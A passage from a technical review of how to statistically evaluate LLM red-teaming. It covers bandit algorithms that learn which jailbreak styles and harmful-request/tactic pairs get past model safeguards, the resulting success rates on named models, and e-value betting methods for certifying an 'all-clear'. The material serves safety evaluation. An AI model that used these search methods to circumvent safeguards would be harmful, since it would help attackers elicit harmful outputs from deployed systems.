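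With one attempt per request, Red-Bandit was behind on five of the six models because it used many attempts to try styles that didn't work well. With ten attempts, it was ahead on all six. These figures rely on a keyword judge. In a second test, judged by a trained classifier, Red-Bandit succeeded on at most 53.5% of requests on Qwen-7B with ten attempts and 72.5% with twenty. One fixed string of optimized characters succeeded on 73.3%.

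A separate experiment on Llama 3.1 8B shows how much the bandit contributed, which the comparison with Atoxia can't show because the two methods also write their attacks differently. With an ordinary language model writing the attacks, a single attempt succeeded 38.5% of the time when the style was random and 50.9% when the bandit chose it, or 24% fewer attempts per success. With attack models trained for each style, the bandit raised the success rate only from 55.8% to 58.7%, or 5% fewer attempts per success. The second gain amounts to three of the 104 requests and could easily be due to chance.

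Ziakas and colleagues suggest using the bandit's choices to diagnose a model's weaknesses, but its two selection rules, ε-greedy and UCB, often led to different diagnoses. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, ε-greedy used uncommon dialects in 71.3% of its attempts and historical scenarios in 5.7%. UCB used historical scenarios most, at 34.7%, and dialects in only 10.3%. Rarely used styles are an even bigger problem for ruling out weak spots, because they get too few attempts. On GPT-4o, ε-greedy chose uncommon dialects 0.2% of the time, or about two attempts out of a possible 1,040, while ruling out one family takes 59.

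### Learning from similar attacks

Treating every arm separately is hopeless when there are millions of them. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, combine 50,500 harmful requests with 13,311 attack tactics, which makes about 672 million pairs. Almost every pair is new when the method tries it, so the method has to learn from similar pairs:

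1. Draw 500 pairs at random.
2. Describe the request and the tactic in each pair by ten numbers each, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. Predict each pair's chance of success with a small neural network. Add random variation to the prediction, with more of it for pairs unlike those already tried.
4. Try the pair with the highest result, and update the network. If the attack succeeds, block that exact pair from being used again.

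Step 3 is a form of Thompson sampling. Zymet and colleagues ran a "subtle" version, which explores widely, and an "aggressive" one, which concentrates on what has worked. They compared both with random pairs over 10,000 attempts per model:

| Target model | Success rate, random | Success rate, subtle | Success rate, aggressive | Fewer attempts per success, aggressive against random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
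| Mistral-7B | 25.2% | 36.3% | 56.7% | 56% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8.8% | 15.5% | 45.0% | 81% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.3% | 24.7% | 55.8% | 67% |

These savings are large, but they are much smaller for a red team that wants to find different problems. On Llama 3 70B, the aggressive version had five times as many successes as random choice, but its successes involved 1,052 different requests, compared with 864 for random choice. The subtle version reached more, with 1,321 different requests from only 1,552 successes.

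The bandit also seems to have learned more about requests than about tactics. On Mistral-7B, the aggressive version still used about 480 different tactics in every 500 successes, while its requests became more and more alike. Zymet and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' safeguards depend more on the type of request than on the type of tactic. A red team measuring a family's success rate can't save probes this way, because it has to draw requests at random.

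To test whether it matters how the pairs are described, Zymet and colleagues replaced the embedding model with BERT, an older model whose training doesn't group texts by meaning in the same way. The bandit then learned more slowly and reached a lower success rate. It also learned more slowly with 50 numbers per text than with ten. Sharing information therefore helped most when a few numbers captured the similarities that mattered, as linear bandit theory suggests.

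The bandit's learning partly carried over to another model. After training on Mistral-7B, the aggressive version succeeded 25.4% of the time on Llama 3 70B without further learning, almost three times the rate for random pairs but well below the 45.0% it reached when it learned on Llama 3 70B. Old results can give a search a head start, as they also did in *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming*.

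### Forecasting which search will pay off

A red team may also have to choose between two ways of generating attacks before it knows which works better. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict this from small samples. They measured each prompt's probability p of producing the harmful output, which is above zero even for a prompt that nearly always fails. They converted the ten highest values in the sample to −ln(−ln p) and fitted a straight line relating this score to the logarithm of how rare such a prompt is. Extending the line gives a forecast of the highest p among many more prompts.

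The red-teaming test compared two ways to search for the prompt with the highest p using a fixed amount of computing. A weaker model could write many prompts, or a better model that needed 10 to 100 times as much computing per prompt could write fewer. The forecasts picked the better option in 63% of 223 settings. Always picking the option that was better more often would have been right in 54%. When the two options' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. Jones and colleagues don't report how much computing the forecasts would save.

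Forecasts like these concern prompts that nobody has run yet, as an all-clear must. But in the paper's main test, the forecasts of the highest p were too low 34% of the time, and the limit for an all-clear is 5%. The forecasts also assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the sample, and an attacker has no reason to keep to that distribution.

### Picking the best model or prompt

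C-LUCB, the algorithm that uses pseudo-rewards, needed about a third fewer samples to find the most popular film genre. The nearest equivalent for language models is an algorithm from 2024 called UCB-E-LRF, which Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2024), in *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, designed to find the best of many models or prompts on a fixed set of questions. The full results would form a table with a row for each model or prompt and a column for each question. The algorithm fills in only part of it:

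1. Evaluate a random 5% of the cells.
2. Approximate every cell as the product of one number for its row and one for its column. (This is a *low-rank* approximation, here of rank 1.) Repeat the fit 64 times, leaving out some of the results each time.
3. Use the average of the 64 predictions to fill the empty cells, and their spread as a measure of uncertainty.
4. Choose the row with the highest estimated average plus a bonus for uncertainty. In that row, evaluate the cells with the most uncertain predictions, then return to step 2.

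A simpler version, UCB-E, treats the rows separately and picks questions at random. According to Zhou, Belardi and colleagues, the two algorithms found the best row with 5% to 15% of the evaluations. In one test with 153 models and 805 questions, both needed about 8% of the table, while non-adaptive methods needed 80% to 90%.

Since UCB-E did this without sharing information, most of the saving came from giving up early on poor models. The low-rank part helped when many rows had similar averages. In choosing among about 200 similar prompts, it reduced the evaluations needed by a further 10% of the table compared with UCB-E. On easier tasks, it increased them by 2% to 3% of the table. Much of its benefit on the hard tasks came from choosing which questions to ask. When Zhou, Belardi and colleagues picked questions at random and used the low-rank predictions only to estimate averages, the algorithm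 did clearly worse.

The researchers could see when an algorithm had found the best row because they already had the full table, but a user wouldn't know. For the test with 153 models, UCB-E's proven guarantee reaches 95% confidence only after about 1.9 million evaluations, 15 times the number of cells in the table.

In red teaming, the rows would be attack families and the columns harmful requests. UCB-E-LRF could then find the strongest family with few probes. But its predictions for empty cells are best guesses, not upper limits. It would also soon stop testing the weaker families, which must be covered too when ruling out weak spots.

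### Estimating an average score

*Active testing* reduces the number of answers that someone has to label as right or wrong. A surrogate, which is a model that takes less compute to run, predicts where the tested model is likely to fail, and the tester checks those inputs more often. To keep the estimated average unbiased, the tester gives more weight to results from inputs that were less likely to be selected. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, tried this on text classification and found a typical squared error 32% lower than with random sampling. Squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so active testing would need roughly a third fewer labels to match random sampling. It failed in one case where many of the labels were wrong, so it may also fail for red teams with unreliable judges.

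The method doesn't work well on models that write their answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* that versions adapted to such models did no better than random sampling. If the surrogate predicts no failure on an input but the tested model fails, that single failure gets a huge weight and distorts the average.

Their own method has a smaller model answer every question ten times and sorts the questions into five groups by how much the answers disagree. It samples more from groups whose results are likely to vary, then combines the groups' results, weighted by group size. This needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than random sampling, with an average of 22.9%. Dividing the labels among these groups differently would improve the method little. In one test, its squared error was 16% below that of random sampling, and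 the best possible division would have made it 17% below.

Results from other models can save many more probes. In *ProEval*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use them to learn which inputs models tend to fail on together, so a result on one input also changes the predictions for others. They then test the input that most reduces uncertainty about the average. They report getting within one percentage point of the true average with 8 to 65 times fewer samples than competing methods, often with 1 to 27 inputs. By comparison, Helm and colleagues' map of models added little after 50 probes of the new model.

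An estimate from so few inputs is mostly a prediction based on other models. Huang and colleagues assume that the new model's scores follow the same distribution as those of the earlier models, and warn that unsuitable models make the estimates worse. Their system therefore groups models that behave similarly and gives no estimate if the new model's group has fewer than three members. A model with unusually strong or otherwise unusual safety training might end up in such a group.

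*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) also uses earlier models' results to choose questions, but its confidence intervals remain correct even if the predictions from those results are wrong. The width of the intervals still shrinks only roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of questions, so halving it takes about four times as many questions.

A method for auditing fairness comes closer to a structured bandit. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) describes how to find the smallest and largest fairness gaps among surrogate models that agree with the answers so far. The next query can then be one on which these surrogates disagree. The paper reports a significant reduction in queries. The upper end of such an interval could serve as a ceiling in red teaming, but only if some surrogate behaves like the audited model. That is a strong assumption when the surrogate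 is a small model such as BERT and the audited model is GPT-4.1 mini.

None of this reduces the 59 probes needed to rule out one family without further assumptions. If the family succeeds on exactly 5% of every kind of request, choosing some kinds more often makes no difference. A cleverer choice of requests helps only if the red team can exclude this possibility.

### Why faster searches don't give faster all-clears

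No published study seems to count how many probes an adaptive method needs to rule out weak spots in a language model. The closest is *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which estimates how many prompts have a probability of good behavior above some threshold, such as 95%. Each arm is a single prompt, and each pull is one reply. The method keeps a separate distribution for each prompt and repeats the prompt whose next reply should most reduce uncertainty about the count.

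Compared with equal sampling, this method took 43% to 44% fewer replies on two tests of AI agents and less than half as many on a test that compares two chat models. But it had little advantage on 100 harmful requests to GPT-4o mini, because the model's refusal behavior was nearly the same on almost all of them. When all prompts have the same record, the method samples them equally, so a red team testing a well-defended model would also gain little from it.

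The rules in Red-Bandit wouldn't save any probes either if every probe failed. UCB would always choose the family with the fewest probes, so it would divide the probes equally and need the full 1,180 to give 20 families 59 each. With ε-greedy, all 20 success rates would be tied at zero. If it always broke ties in favor of the first family on the list, each of the others would get 0.5% of the probes, and it would take about 11,800 probes to give each of them an average of 59.

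A method that finds weak spots quickly can also rule them out quickly, but only if it is fast for every possible weak spot. After enough probes, it would almost certainly have found any that existed, so finding none is good evidence that there are none. Suppose one family succeeds 5% of the time and the other 19 never do. If each probe uses a family chosen at random, 0.25% of probes succeed on average, so it takes 1,197 probes to have a 95% chance of at least one success, almost the same as the 1,180 needed for an all-clear.

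If an adaptive method were always five times as fast, about 240 failed probes would be enough. Zymet and colleagues' bandit produced successes about five times as fast as random choice on Llama 3 70B, but it had thousands of successes to learn from. If only one family is weak, a method that treats families separately learns nothing about where to look until its first success, and that success already blocks the all-clear under the zero-success rule.

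Using results from other attack families or earlier models to choose tests could speed up the search for that first success if those results were a good guide to where attacks work. If they were misleading, the search would be slower than random choice, and a run of failures would be weaker evidence that the model has no weak spots.

Requiring a guarantee can also eliminate the savings from stopping early. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) presents a rule for stopping once an AI agent's most frequent answer is certain, but reports that the rule stops too late to save anything at realistic budgets. At a permitted error of 5%, its formula requires about 53 samples even if every answer is the same.

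## Can an adaptively chosen set of probes support an all-clear?

An adaptive red team uses the results so far to decide which family to probe next and when to stop. Ordinary confidence limits don't account for either decision, and the resulting errors can let weak families pass.

An ordinary upper confidence limit assumes that the number of probes doesn't depend on the results. Suppose a red team plans 59 probes but extends the test to 93 if one succeeds. A family in which 5% of attacks succeed then has about a 7.5% chance of passing, up from 4.85% with 59 probes alone. If the red team recalculates the limit after every probe and passes the family as soon as the limit drops below 5%, the chance of passing reaches 14.8% within 286 probes.

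The error rate keeps growing with the number of checks. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis testing with e-values*, explain that a tester willing to continue long enough is typically guaranteed to reject a true hypothesis, which statisticians call "sampling to a foregone conclusion". In simulations, *Always Valid Inference* (2015) found more than twice the intended error rate at 10,000 observations. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated survey experiments with a check after every 10 respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th. Ordinary tests again gave far too many false positives, while a method designed for repeated checks kept the false positive rate below 5%.

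A second problem is that choosing families by their results biases their observed success rates. Suppose a red team runs ten probes of each family, and ten more only if one of the first ten succeeded. A family with a true success rate of 5% will then have an observed rate of 3.5% on average, because the team stops after ten failures but dilutes early successes with more probes. Xu, Wang and Ramdas (2021), in *A unified framework for bandit multiple testing*, note that any useful bandit algorithm biases the arms' averages, even if the total number of pulls is fixed.

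### Evidence as winnings from a bet

Statisticians can avoid both problems with an *e-process*, a running measure of evidence that stays valid whenever the tester stops. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, explain it as a betting game. The red team starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis that a family is weak, staking all its money on each probe. Before each probe, it decides what each result will pay. If the hypothesis is true, the payoffs must return at most a dollar on average for each dollar staked.

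If the family really is weak, no way of betting or stopping can make the money grow on average. The chance of ever reaching 1/δ dollars is therefore at most δ. For an error of 5%, the target is $20. If the red team had more than a 5% chance of reaching $20 against a weak family, it could stop there and make more than $1 on average, which the rules don't allow. (Failing to reach $20 doesn't show that the family is weak, because the red team may just have bet badly.)

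A simple bet uses a likelihood ratio, as Abraham Wald's sequential tests did in the 1940s. Suppose the red team expects a success rate of about 1%. Each failed probe multiplies the team's money by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042, and each success multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. If the true rate is 5%, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 1.042 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1, so the bet is fair. At any higher rate, the team loses money on average.

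Here is a run in which the 31st probe succeeds and all the others fail:

| Probes so far | Successes so far | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | $1.00 |
| 30 | 0 | $3.45 |
| 31 | 1 | $0.69 |
| 70 | 1 | $3.44 |
| 112 | 1 | $19.46 |
| 113 | 1 | $20.28 |

The red team rules out the family after 113 probes. Without the success, it would have needed 73. It can check its money after every probe, and it doesn't have to decide in advance how many successes to allow.

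The number of probes depends on the success rate for which the red team designs the bet:

| Rate the bet is designed for | Probes needed if none succeeds | Average probes needed if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59 | – (one success loses everything) |
| 1% | 73 | about 122 |
| 3% | 144 | about 194 |

The first row is the zero-success rule, since 59 failures turn $1 into (1/0.95)^59 dollars, or $20.62. If the red team instead splits its dollar between the first two bets, it needs 64 failures in a row, but a success no longer loses everything. All of these options require far fewer tests than Kaufmann and colleagues' stopping rule, which requires roughly 340 straight failures.

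If all 20 families have a 1% success rate, the 1% bet clears them with about 2,440 probes on average. The plan with a fixed number of probes took 5,720, and the theoretical minimum for unrelated families is 2,140.

### Which choices the bet allows

The probes don't have to be independent. Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that a likelihood-ratio bet stays valid as long as every probe of a weak family has at least a 5% chance of success, given all earlier results. A tester can therefore use those results to choose which family to probe next, because a random draw from a weak family's pool succeeds at least 5% of the time whatever happened earlier. But choosing requests within the family can break the condition. A tester who kept returning to the kinds of request the model had already refused could easily reach $20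 even though the family was weak.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns that an expert who runs a hundred probes, each based on the last, has run only one trial. The red team can still test an attack that develops over a series of probes, but the 5% threshold then applies to whole campaigns instead of single probes. Ruling out such an attack takes 59 campaigns, each started from scratch and all unsuccessful, or 5,900 probes if each campaign has 100.

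### Twenty bets at once

To give an all-clear, the red team has to reject the hypothesis that at least one of the 20 families is weak. Chugg and colleagues explain that when a hypothesis covers several possibilities, the evidence against it is the smallest amount won in any of the separate games. The red team therefore opens a $1 account for each family and gives the all-clear once every account has reached $20. If a family is weak, its account has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. As in Berger's proof, the red team doesn't need to correct for multiple testing.

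Xu and colleagues use the same accounts to produce a list of findings, and a red team could use their method to list the families it has ruled out. With 20 families and a 5% error rate, each family on a list of n needs at least $400/n in its account. A list of all 20 needs $20 in each account. A list of ten needs $40 in each, which takes 72 straight failures per family with the 0% bet. On average, at most 5% of the entries on such a list are wrong. To be 95% confident that the whole list is correct, the red team would need $400 in every account, which takes 117 straight failures per family, the same number as the Bonferroni correction.

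### Betting for and against the auditor

An auditor may not have a list of families at all. Zhou and colleagues studied audits in which the auditor can pick any group of inputs at each step. They define a *failure mode* as a group that makes up at least a given share of all inputs and on which the system's average score is below a threshold. Their framework tests two hypotheses:

- The model's hypothesis is that no failure mode exists.
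- The auditor's hypothesis is that the auditor's strategy will settle on a failure mode by test case number m, a budget set in advance.

The auditor bets against both hypotheses. Reaching $20 against the first shows the system has a failure mode, and reaching $20 against the second means it has passed this audit. The two bets need no correction for multiple testing because the hypotheses can't both be true.

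Zhou and colleagues prove that an auditor can't end the audit early because everything looks fine. Before test case m, no test that remains valid whenever the auditor stops can reject the auditor's hypothesis with a probability higher than its permitted error, even if the hypothesis is false. The proof compares two auditors who choose the same groups up to test case m − 1. After that, the first never settles on a failure mode, while the second does. Their results through test case m − 1 have the same distribution, so a test would by then reject the first auditor's false hypothesis as often as the second's true one, and a valid test can reject a true hypothesis with at most its permitted error probability. The bet against the auditor's hypothesis therefore starts at test case m.

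With a 5% threshold and m = 40, an auditor could pass a model after 98 probes: 39 to explore, then 59 refusals in a row. That is a twelfth of the 1,180 probes needed for an all-clear, but it supports a much weaker claim. Suppose one of 20 families succeeds 20% of the time and the others never do. If the auditor picks families at random, there is a 37% chance that all 98 probes fail and the model passes. The pass is correct about the auditor's strategy, which never settled on the weak family, but the model still has a weak spot.

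### What happened in the experiments

Zhou and colleagues first ran simulated audits with 448 graduate-level science questions. They set the probability of a correct answer for each type of question and made chemistry the weak subject. Accuracy on chemistry questions was 25% to 40% in the most severe version and 60% to 77% in the mildest, with a threshold of 85%. The budget m was 40, each audit could use up to 250 questions, and they repeated every setting 100 times.

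The study compared several kinds of auditor. One sampled evenly across subjects and levels of education. Another trained a model on 30 extra questions to predict where the system would fail, and never updated that model. The adaptive auditor had no information about subjects, but it retrained its prediction model after every answer and concentrated on the questions where it predicted the worst performance.

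The adaptive auditor found the failure mode much more often than the two fixed ones. It did best when it estimated the likely failure rate from the results and divided its stake among many possible starting points, which reduced its betting losses while it was still learning. An auditor that knew the weak subgroup from the start needed as few as 15 to 25 questions.

The fixed auditors often passed systems that had a failure mode. Zhou and colleagues point out that these passes were mathematically correct, since they rejected only the hypothesis that this particular auditor would find a failure mode. A weak auditor makes that hypothesis false, so it is more likely to give a pass. When the system had no failure mode, no method reported one, and all usually gave a pass. The adaptive auditors needed substantially more questions to give a pass because they were better at finding questions on which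 the system did relatively badly.

The second experiment used a real system that extracts information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes with a language model. Human experts had labeled 81 notes in 28 categories, which gave 2,268 comparisons. The system agreed with the experts 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% between categories and was below the 83% threshold in 11 of them. The adaptive auditor learned to sample the weak categories more often (the correlation between a category's accuracy and how often the auditor sampled it was −0.84). The same bet again found the failure most often. Only an auditor who knew in advance which categories were weak needed fewer samples.

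### When a pass applies to the whole system

Zhou and colleagues prove that the two hypotheses become exact opposites as m grows without limit, so a pass would then mean that there is no failure mode. The proof assumes that the auditor's strategy always ends up on a failure mode if one exists, which is true of many learning strategies, including some bandit algorithms. The theorem doesn't show how large m must be in practice.

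For a red team, m would have to be large enough to find the hardest weak spot. With random search, that takes about as many probes as the all-clear itself, so the red team saves none. A smaller m is enough only if the red team knows that its strategy finds the weak spot faster than random search on every model that has one.

Kaur suggests measuring an auditor's strength with a *positive control*, a reference model known to have the weakness. Suppose a campaign succeeds on such a model 90% of the time. If the same were true of every weak model, two independent campaigns would both fail on a weak model only 1% of the time, so two failures would be enough for an all-clear. But a reference model shows how well the auditor finds known weaknesses, and the tested model may have others.

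Zhou and colleagues caution that when auditors write their own test cases, the result applies only to the auditors' own, possibly biased, picture of the inputs. Red teams usually write their own attacks, so a pass may mean only that the model resists the kinds of attack that red team tends to produce.

### Using correlations only to choose probes

A red team that has a list of families can use correlations without relying on them for the all-clear. Xu and colleagues separate a bandit algorithm into a part that chooses arms and a part that counts evidence. Their error guarantee comes entirely from the second part, so it holds for any way of choosing arms, any stopping rule and any dependence between arms. For a red team, the design would be:

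1. Open a $1 account for each family.
2. Choose the next family by any method, such as a latent-factor model, old test results or a hunch.
3. Draw an attack and a request at random from that family's pool, run the probe, and update only that family's account.
4. Stop probing a family once its account reaches $20.
5. Give the all-clear only when all 20 accounts have reached $20.

If the assumed correlations are wrong, the red team may probe the families in a bad order, but a weak family still has at most a 5% chance of passing.

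Good correlations make weak spots much easier to find. Suppose again that one family succeeds 20% of the time and the other 19 never do. The table assumes the red team uses the 0% bet and drops a family after 59 straight failures.

| How the red team chooses families | Average probes to the first success, if the correlations point to the weak family | The same, if they point away from it | Probes for an all-clear if no attack ever succeeds |
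|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 100 | 100 | 1,180 |
| By the correlations half the time, otherwise at random | 10 | up to about 200 | 1,180 |
| Always by the correlations | 5 | up to 1,126 | 1,180 |

Mixing in random choices is cheap insurance. It costs about five extra probes when the correlations are right and saves hundreds when they are badly wrong. (For the all-clear, random choice has to skip families that the red team has already ruled out.)

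The last column is the same in every row because each family needs its own 59 failures. Correlations can still reduce the number of probes somewhat by helping the red team choose its bets. The red team only has to fix a bet before the probe, so it can base the bet on results from other families. If it correctly infers from role-play results that encoding succeeds about 1% of the time, it can use the 1% bet instead of the 3% bet and needs about 122 probes on average instead of 194. A wrong estimate means more probes but doesn't make a false all-clear more likely. Even with the best bet, the average can't fall much below 122, so the red team still has to probe every family.

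*CELEUS* (2026) uses a similar separation to estimate a language model's average score. It predicts the results for questions that haven't been evaluated, then corrects the estimate with each real evaluation, giving more weight to questions it was unlikely to select. Its confidence intervals stay valid whenever testing stops, even if the predictions are poor, and it reached the target precision with 54% to 62% fewer evaluations than other methods. The paper contrasts this with Cer-Eval, an earlier method that uses the same results to group the questions and to calculate the interval. In one test, Cer-Eval's intervals could miss the true score more often than they should. As with other estimates of an average, the saving in evaluations doesn't apply to an all-clear.

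### The price of not borrowing evidence

Counting only direct probes takes 1,180 probes, compared with 97 in the plan based on pseudo-rewards, but the all-clear no longer depends on the 2% ceiling.

If the ceiling is wrong, and encoding succeeds 20% of the time while the reference family never does, the 97-probe plan always clears the model. With separate accounts and the 0% bet, encoding passes only if 59 of its own probes fail in a row, a chance of about two in a million. A family that succeeds exactly 5% of the time has a higher chance of passing, 4.85%, but that is still within the permitted error.

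A red team could compromise by borrowing evidence for only some families, but an error in any one of the ceilings it uses could make the all-clear false. If the red team can't probe every family, it should at least report separately which families it ruled out by probing them directly and which by assumption. Readers who doubt the assumption can then still use the results for the directly probed families.

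### Families missing from the list

Even full accounts of 20 attack families provide no evidence about a 21st. Kaur shows that a test with no harmful responses puts an upper limit on the harm rate only for the kinds of input it sampled. The rate for other inputs could be anything unless a further assumption links them to the sampled ones.

One such assumption is that the 20 families are a random sample of all attack families. Even then, knowing for certain that none of the 20 is weak would show only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 14% of all families are weak. This bound is probably too optimistic, because red teams list the families they know, and developers are more likely to have trained their models against those.

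Automated attackers don't solve this problem. OpenAI's GPT-Red succeeded more often than human red-teamers on a set of prompt injection tasks, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that humans may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider. Kaur recommends that developers also report how often attacks from held-out families succeed. A red team could do this by asking outsiders to invent a new family after safety training has ended. If the new family is a weak spot, the all-clear for the original 20 may still be true, but it is a poor guide to the model's overall safety.

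An all-clear also applies only to the conditions tested. Singh proves that a stricter statistical test can't by itself protect against adversaries who adapt afterwards.
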